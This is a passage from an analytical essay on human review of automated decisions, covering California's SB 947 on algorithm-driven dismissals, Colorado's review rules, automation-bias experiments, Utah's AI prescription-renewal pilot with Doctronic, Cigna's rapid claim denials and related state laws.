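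The company may not let the software dismiss the worker. If a manager makes the decision but "primarily relies" on the score, the company must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The reviewer may use the data behind the score, or other information such as the worker's supervisor evaluations, her personnel file or interviews with witnesses. If the company cannot corroborate the score, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the company may not use it to dismiss her.

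When the company tells the driver she has lost her job, it must give her a separate written notice. The notice must state that the company relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name someone she can contact. She may then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. The Act does not give her a right to respond before the decision or to appeal it afterwards.

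The ban on uncorroborated output gives the reviewer more power than most oversight rules do. She has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because the company cannot ignore her objection to the score. However, it can still dismiss the driver on other evidence.

The Act does much less to secure their other conditions. It does not require the reviewer to have training, a minimum amount of time, or independence from whoever wants the driver dismissed. Nothing in the text clearly stops the company from choosing the manager who proposed the dismissal as reviewer. The Act forbids retaliation against an employee who assists its enforcement "in any manner", so a reviewer who refused to corroborate a score might have some protection, but the clause seems to be aimed at the employee whose job is at risk.

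In June 2026 the bill still required the reviewer to investigate independently. The final wording lets the reviewer compare the score with the data that produced it instead. For the van driver, that data might be a log showing that she followed other cars too closely 14 times in a month. The log will match the score because the software calculated the score from it. Only the video or the driver's own account could show that other cars had cut in front of her. A conscientious reviewer may watch the video, but the Act does not clearly require it.

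### What the legislature left out

Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), SB 7 would have covered virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. It would have protected independent contractors and required most employers to give notice before they used such software. In the veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, because employers could use ratings to reward good staff. Elletson reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025) that Newsom first wanted to see how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations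 worked.

SB 947 omitted the advance notice and the restriction on ratings, and legislators then narrowed it further. They replaced "worker" with "employee", deleted "deactivation" and removed a worker's right to sue for damages, according to the summaries of each version in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The Act therefore leaves out gig workers, who take single jobs through an app. The Uber and Ola drivers who brought the Amsterdam cases would have no claim under it unless a court held that they were employees.

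It also leaves out job applicants. The Assembly committee's analysis suggests that they need protection at least as much. It describes how the journalist Hilke Schellmann tested a tool that scores recorded interviews and kept getting high marks, although she answered its prompt by reading an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. A dismissed employee knows what she has lost and may have colleagues and a work record that contradict the software, while a rejected applicant usually has no idea why she failed. The practical argument for leaving out hiring is that an employer may reject hundreds of applicants for each employee it dismisses.

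Unionised employers can opt out of the Act if their collective agreement explicitly waives it and protects workers from algorithmic management. This exception is easier to defend than the others because a union can bargain for a better form of review than the Act requires.

### When reliance is "primary"

The Act does not define "primarily", and lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect that courts will have to. The duties to corroborate, to notify and to describe the employee's data apply only to an employer who relies primarily on a system. The van company need do none of these things if it maintains that it considered the score alongside the supervisor's opinion, even if she formed that opinion by looking at the score.

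This word probably matters more than the ban on relying "solely" on software. In a campaign letter to the legislature, unions and advocacy groups supporting the bill cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers. A fifth of those managers, or about 12 per cent of everyone surveyed, let it make final decisions with no human input. The survey is rough evidence, but if it is approximately right, most managers who use AI for such decisions already take some part in them.

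The burden of proof helps the employee. Once she shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the Act. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not meet a similar burden. But the employee first has to find out about the system, and she gets notice under the Act only if the employer accepts that it primarily relied on it. An employer that wrongly denies this will not send one. Under SB 7, she would have learned about the system from the advance notice.

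The burden-of-proof clause also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It applies once someone has shown that a system made a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", a phrase left over from the version that covered gig workers. The same sentence later refers to termination, so courts will probably apply the clause to dismissals, as the National Law Review's lawyers do. An employer with a weak case may still argue that the clause covers only discipline.

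Courts could interpret "primarily" the way the CJEU treated the SCHUFA credit score, by asking how strongly the decision-maker draws on the output. If a manager dismissed 48 of the last 50 drivers the software flagged and hardly anyone else, that would be some evidence of primary reliance. As with the banks, a careful manager with accurate software might have the same record. But a finding of primary reliance would only require the employer to corroborate and notify, which is a much lighter consequence than a ban.

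### The price of a violation

An employee dismissed in breach of SB 947 cannot sue under the Act for her lost wages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. According to another commentary in the National Law Review (2026), which is sympathetic to employees, they may be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act. Such a suit would not compensate the employee for her lost wages or distress.

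If a proper review takes $100 worth of a manager's time, an employer that considers only the fixed $500 penalty would save money by skipping the review unless it expected a fine in more than one case out of five. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, injunctions and lawyers' fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier for a large company that dismisses many people by the same method. A small company may face only the $500 penalty under the Act, though the employee might have a claim under another law, such as the law against discrimination.

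A bill in Congress, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let individuals sue for actual damages or up to $20,000 per violation, rising to $40,000 if the violation is wilful or repeated. According to one commentary, the bill is unlikely to advance.

### Two other tests for a reviewer

California's privacy regulations describe the human reviewer more fully than SB 947 does. *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026), a lawyers' article published by Legal 500, explains that the regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as making the decision only if she understands and evaluates the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions about people, including employment decisions, must comply by 1 January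 2027.

These regulations allow a business to decide without a qualifying reviewer, but it must then meet the obligations for automated decisions, which include letting people opt out in some cases. SB 947 expressly leaves the regulations in force for the businesses they cover. A large California employer's reviewer might therefore satisfy SB 947 because she corroborated a score using the employer's own data, but fail the privacy test because she did not understand the score.

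Colorado has the most demanding definition. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), "meaningful human review" means review by a trained person who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available, understand the main factors behind the output and the system's limitations, and "not default to the system output". Someone reviewing the van driver's case would presumably have to watch the video rather than rely on a log of the software's findings, because the video is primary evidence.

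| | SB 947 | California privacy regulations | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Dismissal and discipline of employees | Significant decisions in employment, housing, education, finance and healthcare | A similar range, plus insurance and essential public services |
| When a person must review | Before an employer uses output it primarily relies on | Whenever the business wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions | After an adverse outcome, on request, if commercially reasonable |
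| What the reviewer must do | Corroborate the decision | Understand the output, consider other information, be able to change the decision | All of this, with training and primary evidence, and without defaulting to the output |
| Start date | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 for existing uses | 1 January 2027 |

Colorado requires this review only if the person asks for it, and then only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A retailer that has rejected 20,000 applicants could argue that it cannot afford to have a trained person reconsider everyone who asks. If regulators accept that argument, applicants will lose the review in the cases where a single software fault harms the most people. The attorney general must issue rules on the review by 1 January 2027, and these may limit the exception.

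Colorado's notice rule, though, is stricter than California's. If the software's output was more than a trivial factor in an adverse decision and affected the outcome, the company must explain the software's part within 30 days. An applicant will therefore learn about a score that influenced her rejection even if it wasn't the primary reason.

Nobody can currently enforce the Colorado law. It replaced a 2024 statute that required developers and users of high-risk AI to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over that statute on 9 April 2026. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued, among other things, that Colorado was violating the First Amendment by forcing the company to change what its Grok model expresses. The US Justice Department joined the case, claiming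 that the statute violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that on 27 April the court approved a delay requested by both xAI and the state. The attorney general may not act on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI need not file the request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The Legal 500 article, dated 10 November, adds that the order also covers the 2026 replacement law and that the state was still working on the rules.

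If the rules come out on the last permitted day, xAI will have until 29 January 2027 to file, and the court will then need time to decide. Only the attorney general can enforce the right to human review, as the law firm Lathrop GPM points out, so an applicant rejected in January could have that right and no one to enforce it. The court has not held any part of the new law invalid. It is unclear how much of xAI's case, which was about preventing discrimination, would apply to a duty to let a person reconsider a decision.

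### Experiments with biased recommendations

All three rules assume that a suitable person will notice when software is wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and published the results in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). The participants decided whom to hire or lend to, some with recommendations from an AI system that discriminated by gender and others with recommendations from one designed to be fair.

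The professionals followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the first system's discrimination. Those who worked with the fair system made less biased choices, although their own prejudices still had some effect. Changing the system therefore reduced discrimination more than having a professional check it. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

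Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in the United States with recommendations that favoured particular races. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant saw five CVs and chose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were equally qualified men from one other racial group. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships. The fifth candidate was unqualified and included to disguise the study's purpose.

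Without AI, or with advice that favoured no race, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, regardless of which group it was. They followed the most biased advice up to 90 per cent of the time. People who had hired before were no less susceptible. The advice also influenced some participants who thought it was poor or unimportant.

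Because the candidates were equally qualified, a participant who followed the AI in a single scenario made no identifiable mistake and could have given sound reasons for each candidate she chose. The discrimination appeared only when the researchers added up many choices. A careful, honest reviewer who examines one file at a time can miss it, and so can anyone who checks the reviewer's work the same way.

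If a reviewer is as likely to overturn good advice as bad, her catch rate equals her wrongful override rate, and by the earlier formula she reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. Participants in the European experiment may have been more discerning than this, because the experiment compared two systems and they may have distinguished good from bad recommendations within each. But they did not treat the discriminatory system with more suspicion than the other.

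Neither experiment affected whether a real applicant got a job. Wilson and colleagues also simulated the AI to control how biased it was, although they based some of the bias on measurements of real models. It is hard to guess whether the experiments overstate or understate how much care recruiters take at work. Recruiters may take more care than online participants because a mistake will hurt someone. They may also take less, because they have a queue of files and a manager who may ask why they rejected the software's choice, while an online participant can disagree with it without consequence.

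It is also unclear how far the results apply to SB 947, because both studies were about selecting strangers. Someone reviewing a dismissal can talk to the employee and her colleagues, and often knows what the job involves. The reviewer is more likely to find a mistake than someone choosing from five CVs, provided she looks beyond the data behind the score.

### Better software and less attentive recruiters

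A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, so its reviewers have less reason to look for them. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) studied this effect in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 applications each. The applicants had taken an international skills test, so he knew their actual ability, which was hard to guess from a CV. Some recruiters worked with a better AI system, some with a worse one and some with none.

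Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate judgments than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on each application and more often accepted the AI's recommendation. Dell'Acqua explains this as a rational way to save effort, much as Sterz and colleagues do. The finding comes from one working paper and one unusually difficult task. If it holds more widely, an employer that has tested its reviewers cannot assume they will do as well after it upgrades the software.

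*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, was until recently the broadest evidence on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI system together did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if a recruiter is right 70 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent, the pair might be right 85 per cent of the time. Both defenders and critics of human oversight can cite such a result, because the pair does better than the recruiter but worse than the software.

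The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Combinations of people and AI did well when the people were better than the AI on their own, and badly when the AI was better. Most of these experiments predate the use of large language models at work, so their averages are now mainly of historical interest. But the pattern may have become more important, because as models improve, AI is better than people at more tasks.

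*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a more successful combination of AI and human judgement, from a field experiment with about 70,000 job applicants. The experiment randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers, and 17 per cent more of them were still in the job after a month. The AI collected information but gave no verdict for the recruiters to approve, which probably made it harder for them to defer to it without thinking.

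There is also evidence from real workplaces that employers lose something when managers overrule software. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, followed 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with staff who left sooner. This lends some support to the business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which told the Assembly committee that SB 947 would discourage tools that could reduce bias. It supports them less on dismissals, because a firm loses less by keeping one mediocre employee than a good employee loses by being dismissed by mistake.

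### What improves review

The best-known remedy for automation bias is to have the reviewer reach a judgment before she sees the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two alternatives with 199 people who replaced ingredients to make meals healthier. Some participants had to decide first and could then revise their answer, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These arrangements reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants disliked the most effective arrangements most, which may be why few companies use them. The arrangements helped mainly people who enjoy thinking hard.

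However, deciding first does not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the tool's answer were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Deciding first can therefore lead people to catch more of a tool's errors but also to wrongly override more of its correct answers. It did not slow the radiologists down, which removes one common objection.

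This exchange may well be worth making for dismissals, where accepting a false score costs the employee her income. It would be harder to justify for hiring, where rejecting a correct recommendation usually means one applicant loses a place to another.

Oversight also depends on what reviewers are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors.

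Wilson and colleagues found a smaller remedy. Participants who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening CVs were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. A single experiment cannot show whether the effect would last through a year of ordinary work. Repairing or withdrawing the software seems more dependable. The Assembly committee notes that Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system in 2015 after realising that it was excluding women because it had been trained on ten years of mostly male CVs.

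### Would corroboration secure it?

SB 947 requires none of these remedies. Under its procedure, a reviewer corroborates an existing output and proposed decision, so she normally knows the machine's answer before she opens the file. The word "corroborate" may make this worse, because it means looking for support. A reviewer looking for support for the van driver's dismissal will find 14 entries in the log, but she might ask for the video if she had to decide whether the driver is dangerous.

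The Act would nevertheless allow an employer to review the case well. The employer could give the video and the personnel file, without the score, to a manager from another depot and ask him to write down whether the driver's conduct justifies dismissal. The driver could give her account before he decided. He would see the score only after deciding, and would then explain any disagreement with it. This fits the statute's list of supporting information, and would not cost much for a few dismissals a month. The employer could also test its reviewers with old cases in which it knows the score was wrong.

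The incentive to do this comes mainly from the burden of proof. An employer that has to show it complied will benefit from a dated, independent judgment, and will have trouble if its only record is a ticked box. Unlike Colorado's law, SB 947 does not direct any official to write detailed rules, so judges and the Labor Commissioner will have to decide what counts as corroboration. If they accept a reviewer's signature and a copy of the log, the careful procedure will give an employer no legal advantage, and competitors can save money by skipping it.

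## Prescription renewals and insurance claims

Utah has been testing whether AI can make a routine medical decision without a doctor. On 6 January 2026 the state announced that an AI system made by the health technology company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. No other state had approved an AI system to take part legally in such decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

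### How the AI renews a prescription

A patient who has run out of refills for a drug such as blood pressure tablets proves her identity online and photographs the pill bottle. Doctronic's system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. A chatbot then asks her whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, new illnesses and recent blood tests. If the AI finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that this almost always takes less than half an hour. At launch the company charged $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

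The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances or injections. It must pass the request to a doctor licensed in Utah if the records conflict, the case is complicated, or an answer raises a safety concern. The patient and the pharmacist can both ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist knows that the renewal came from an AI system.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, reduces doctors' review of prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the doctor's review comes afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside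 Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser plan, in which the company checks 10 per cent of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

If 1 per cent of 1,000 renewals were unsafe, the version of phase two with full review would put all ten in front of a doctor, while the version with a 10 per cent sample would include one on average. Reviewing renewals after they are issued still offers some protection, because a doctor who reads the file the next day can stop most of a 90-day course, although for some drugs one day may be too late.

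Phase one is short given what it has to establish. If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 120 dangerous renewals in every 10,000. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year.

Under the agreement, Utah also will not discipline a doctor who relies on the AI if her only part in a renewal is to be its "named prescriber" and she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is close to what Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call skeuomorphic humanity, although the patient and the pharmacist both know about the AI. A doctor who phones the patient loses this protection and is subject to the ordinary rules of her profession. That is reasonable, since she is then practising medicine, but it gives a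 doctor with a slight doubt a reason not to call.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when a doctor still had to approve every renewal. Converted from percentages into numbers per 100 requests, they look like this:

| Outcome | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72 |
| – first doctor agreed (91%) | about 66 |
| – first doctor wanted more information (9%) | about 6 |
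| – neither the first nor a second doctor approved (3%) | about 2 |
| AI passed the request to a doctor | 28 |
| – doctor thought this was right (69%) | about 19 |
| – doctor thought it overly cautious (31%) | about 9 |

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that the doctors who objected wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and had not found that the drug was wrong for the patient. A second doctor then reviewed each case and usually agreed with the AI. Counting the cases in which the second doctor agreed raises the agreement rate from 91 to 97 per cent.

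The higher figure favours the AI because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could turn an objection into an approval but never the reverse. If second doctors had also reviewed the 91 per cent of cases that the first doctors approved, and had objected to one in twenty of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86 per cent of all cases.

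All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Their judgments may still be right, but the company hoped to need fewer physicians per renewal, and it told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests the system had been too cautious about. The state has since begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample behind the 91 per cent figure as small but does not give the number of cases. If there were 180 recommendations, for example, chance alone could move the figure by about four percentage points in either direction.

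Agreement is also little evidence of what happened to the patients. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a woman forgot to mention that another clinic had found kidney disease, the AI and the doctor could agree completely and both be wrong. Nobody independently established which renewals were correct, so the figures can't be used to calculate a catch rate or a wrongful override rate. When the second doctor overruled the first, the first may have been too cautious, or the second may not have been careful enough. To find out, the state would have to follow the patients for several months and compare them with similar people whose own doctors renewed the same drugs.

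In a status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

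The evidence from before the launch was even weaker. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a state spokeswoman as saying the AI matched doctors more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations whose authors include Doctronic's two founders. The AI and the clinicians agreed on treatment in 99.2 per cent of cases but on the leading diagnosis in only 81 per cent. The gap is not damning, because different illnesses often call for the same treatment. But deciding how to treat a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug she has taken for six years.

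### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment to adjust the dose, look for side effects and make sure the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without one, it said, may spend years on outdated treatment.

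The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and replies that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch. It mainly argues that the pilot was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every refill. This is a good answer for phase one, but it gives no reason to think phase three will be safe, because the purpose of the pilot is to stop reviewing every refill.

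In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gave a better one in a policy memorandum. It compared the AI with what doctors do in practice, much as Lobel recommends. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in Utah can already supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. About 22 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and some of them will stop taking a drug if renewing it means waiting weeks for an appointment. Many patients never get the careful review that the board had described a doctor doing at each renewal.

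The memorandum also concedes much to the critics. A pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, but a chatbot can do neither. Missing records matter most in long-term illness, because the right dose may depend on how a patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed over the year. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled but not her test results.

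Even so, the office decided against making access to full medical records a condition of renewal. It proposed that Doctronic should recommend such access, or a free video appointment, and record why patients decline. One of its reasons was that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, where the office names statins and the diabetes drug metformin, both on the list, as medicines whose safe use depends on laboratory values. The office also proposes laboratory tests for patients taking blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the removal of flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state had allowed all of these drugs before launch.

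Under Green's framework, Utah completed most of the first stage of institutional oversight and skipped the second. It had a written plan, expert vetting, monthly reports and the power to cancel. But it did not put the plan before the public, or even its own medical board, until patients were using the system. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards then raised concerns about several drugs on the list, and the proposed restrictions respond to those concerns. If the state had asked the board members in October 2025, it might have received the same advice before the first renewal.

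### Liability and expansion

The agreement leaves an injured patient free to sue. Doctronic's terms of service, however, disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In March, a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), criticised these disclaimers and the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. In May the state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, but Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, points out in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out who is liable when such a system makes a mistake.

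Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a state accepts a narrow use of AI and soon allows a much wider one. Utah's use widened within the year, mostly through other companies. The state let Legion Health renew some psychiatric drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, approved in October 2026. One covers more renewals, another covers physical therapy plans, and the third lets Nolla Health's AI prescribe acne treatment to people who have never had such treatment. According to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, Nolla's agreement starts more strictly than Doctronic's, because two physicians must approve each prescription in a first stage of four weeks and at least 100 patients.

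Utah approved an AI for first prescriptions before any results had been published from renewals without prior review. Seven months after launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one. Its agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once by up to a year. Approving new pilots is not necessarily reckless, because each has its own conditions, and an acne cream is a fairly safe place to start.

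Utah may soon replace these separate agreements with a general law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft bill for the 2027 session, which the state posted on 24 November. The bill defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. An *assistive* system takes no clinical action until a provider decides. A *directive* system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An *integrated autonomous* system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Doctronic's AI would presumably start in the first class and move through the other two as its doctors withdrew.

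### Denials signed in seconds

Utah said openly when doctors would stop reading the files, but doctors at the insurer Cigna had apparently stopped while still signing the decisions. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, which compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two did not match, the system prepared a denial for a doctor to sign. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues signed denials in batches of 50 without opening the files.

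Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for common, relatively cheap procedures. It added that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it.

The last point is fair, but the patient may still get the bill. One man in the article owed about $350 for a vitamin D test until an outside reviewer found that he had needed it. Few people appeal, and in one internal document Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to do so. PxDx wasn't AI, but the speed of the signatures would be the same problem with a better program.

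These doctors had medical licences and the authority to approve a claim, but they lacked time and, if they did not open the file, information. No one can read 300,000 files in 100 hours, so for most of these patients, the licensed doctor that state rules required must have signed without reading the file. Doctors may still have studied a few claims carefully and signed the rest in bulk, which the average would not show.

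### Who may deny and who may treat

California responded to this kind of practice with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. When a health insurer uses AI, an algorithm or other software to review whether care is medically necessary, the software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

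The law covers any software tool, so Cigna could not have avoided it by saying that PxDx was not AI. It also specifies what the reviewer must consider, which a doctor cannot do in 1.2 seconds. But it sets no minimum time and no limit on how many cases a doctor may decide in an hour. A doctor who opened each file for 40 seconds would be harder to catch. California's regulators would have to check the insurer's records for how long each file was open before the doctor signed the denial. The law also leaves out many people with coverage through work, because federal law largely exempts employers who pay their staff's medical bills themselves from state insurance rules.

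SB 1120 restricts only decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer may let software approve claims. This avoids much of the problem in the earlier error arithmetic, where a reviewer who sees every case can overturn correct decisions. A doctor who reviews only proposed denials can still wrongly approve some of them, but the insurer, not the patient, pays directly for that mistake. If 5 per cent of claims are proposed denials, doctors also need to review only that 5 per cent.

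The same design would not work for prescriptions. If an AI wrongly approves an insurance claim, the patient gets care she might not need, but if it wrongly renews a blood thinner, she may bleed. Doctronic's escalation rule protects patients from unfair refusals by sending doubtful requests to a doctor, but the greater danger is in the renewals the AI does not escalate. Doctors found the AI too cautious in 31 per cent of the escalated cases, but this does patients much less harm. A legislator who wants human review only where it matters most has to consider which mistake would hurt the patient, and that differs between insurance claims and prescription renewals.

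Illinois went further for psychotherapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, and may use an AI-drafted treatment plan if they review and approve it. They may not let AI detect clients' emotions or make therapeutic decisions on its own, and they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients even with qualified oversight. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

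The argument for such a strict rule is that a therapist cannot usefully approve a conversation afterwards. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal person's despair, a review the next day is too late, and reading every message before the client sees it would take about as long as doing the therapy. But many people have no therapist. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or were put in a waiting group. Among users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent, considerably more than in the waiting group. Researchers watched the conversations and stepped in when necessary, which is human-on-the-loop oversight. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist, but that may not be the relevant comparison for someone on a waiting list.

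The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A general chatbot that never uses the word "therapy" may therefore remain available to lonely people without professional supervision. If so, the law could mainly keep supervised products out of Illinois while unsupervised ones remain available.

### Does a doctor improve on the AI?

SB 1120 and the first phase of Utah's pilot both assume that a doctor will make better decisions than the software alone. Trials with written cases give this assumption little support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who had only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored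 about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

Doctors do better when the software is designed to work with them. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the AI that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and set out where they agreed and differed. The 70 clinicians in the study scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, against 75 per cent with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not reliably different from either combination. The doctors therefore did not improve on the AI, which matches the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where combinations did badly if the AI was better than the human.

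An overseer is meant to catch the AI's errors, and Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors perform when the AI is wrong. They gave six cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, while those with unaltered advice scored 85 per cent, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the AI.

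These scores come from written cases, which contain the facts someone thought relevant, in order and in medical language, so they don't show that patients are better off without the doctor. Patients supply facts less reliably. Bean and colleagues asked about 1,300 members of the British public to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. Given the full text, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever methods they normally would. Those consulting the models left out details and did not always recognise the right answer when the chatbot gave it.

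This bears directly on Utah, where the AI has to get the facts from the patient. A doctor who merely rereads the chatbot's transcript is in the position of the doctors in the trials, and probably adds little to a good model. One who notices that there is no recent kidney test, and orders it, adds something the AI did not have. The Utah reviewers who asked for more information in 9 per cent of cases were doing this, or at least trying to. Their requests may have been the most useful part of the review, though they count as disagreement in the results. (An AI could learn to demand the test itself, and the proposed rules for blood thinners would in effect require this.)

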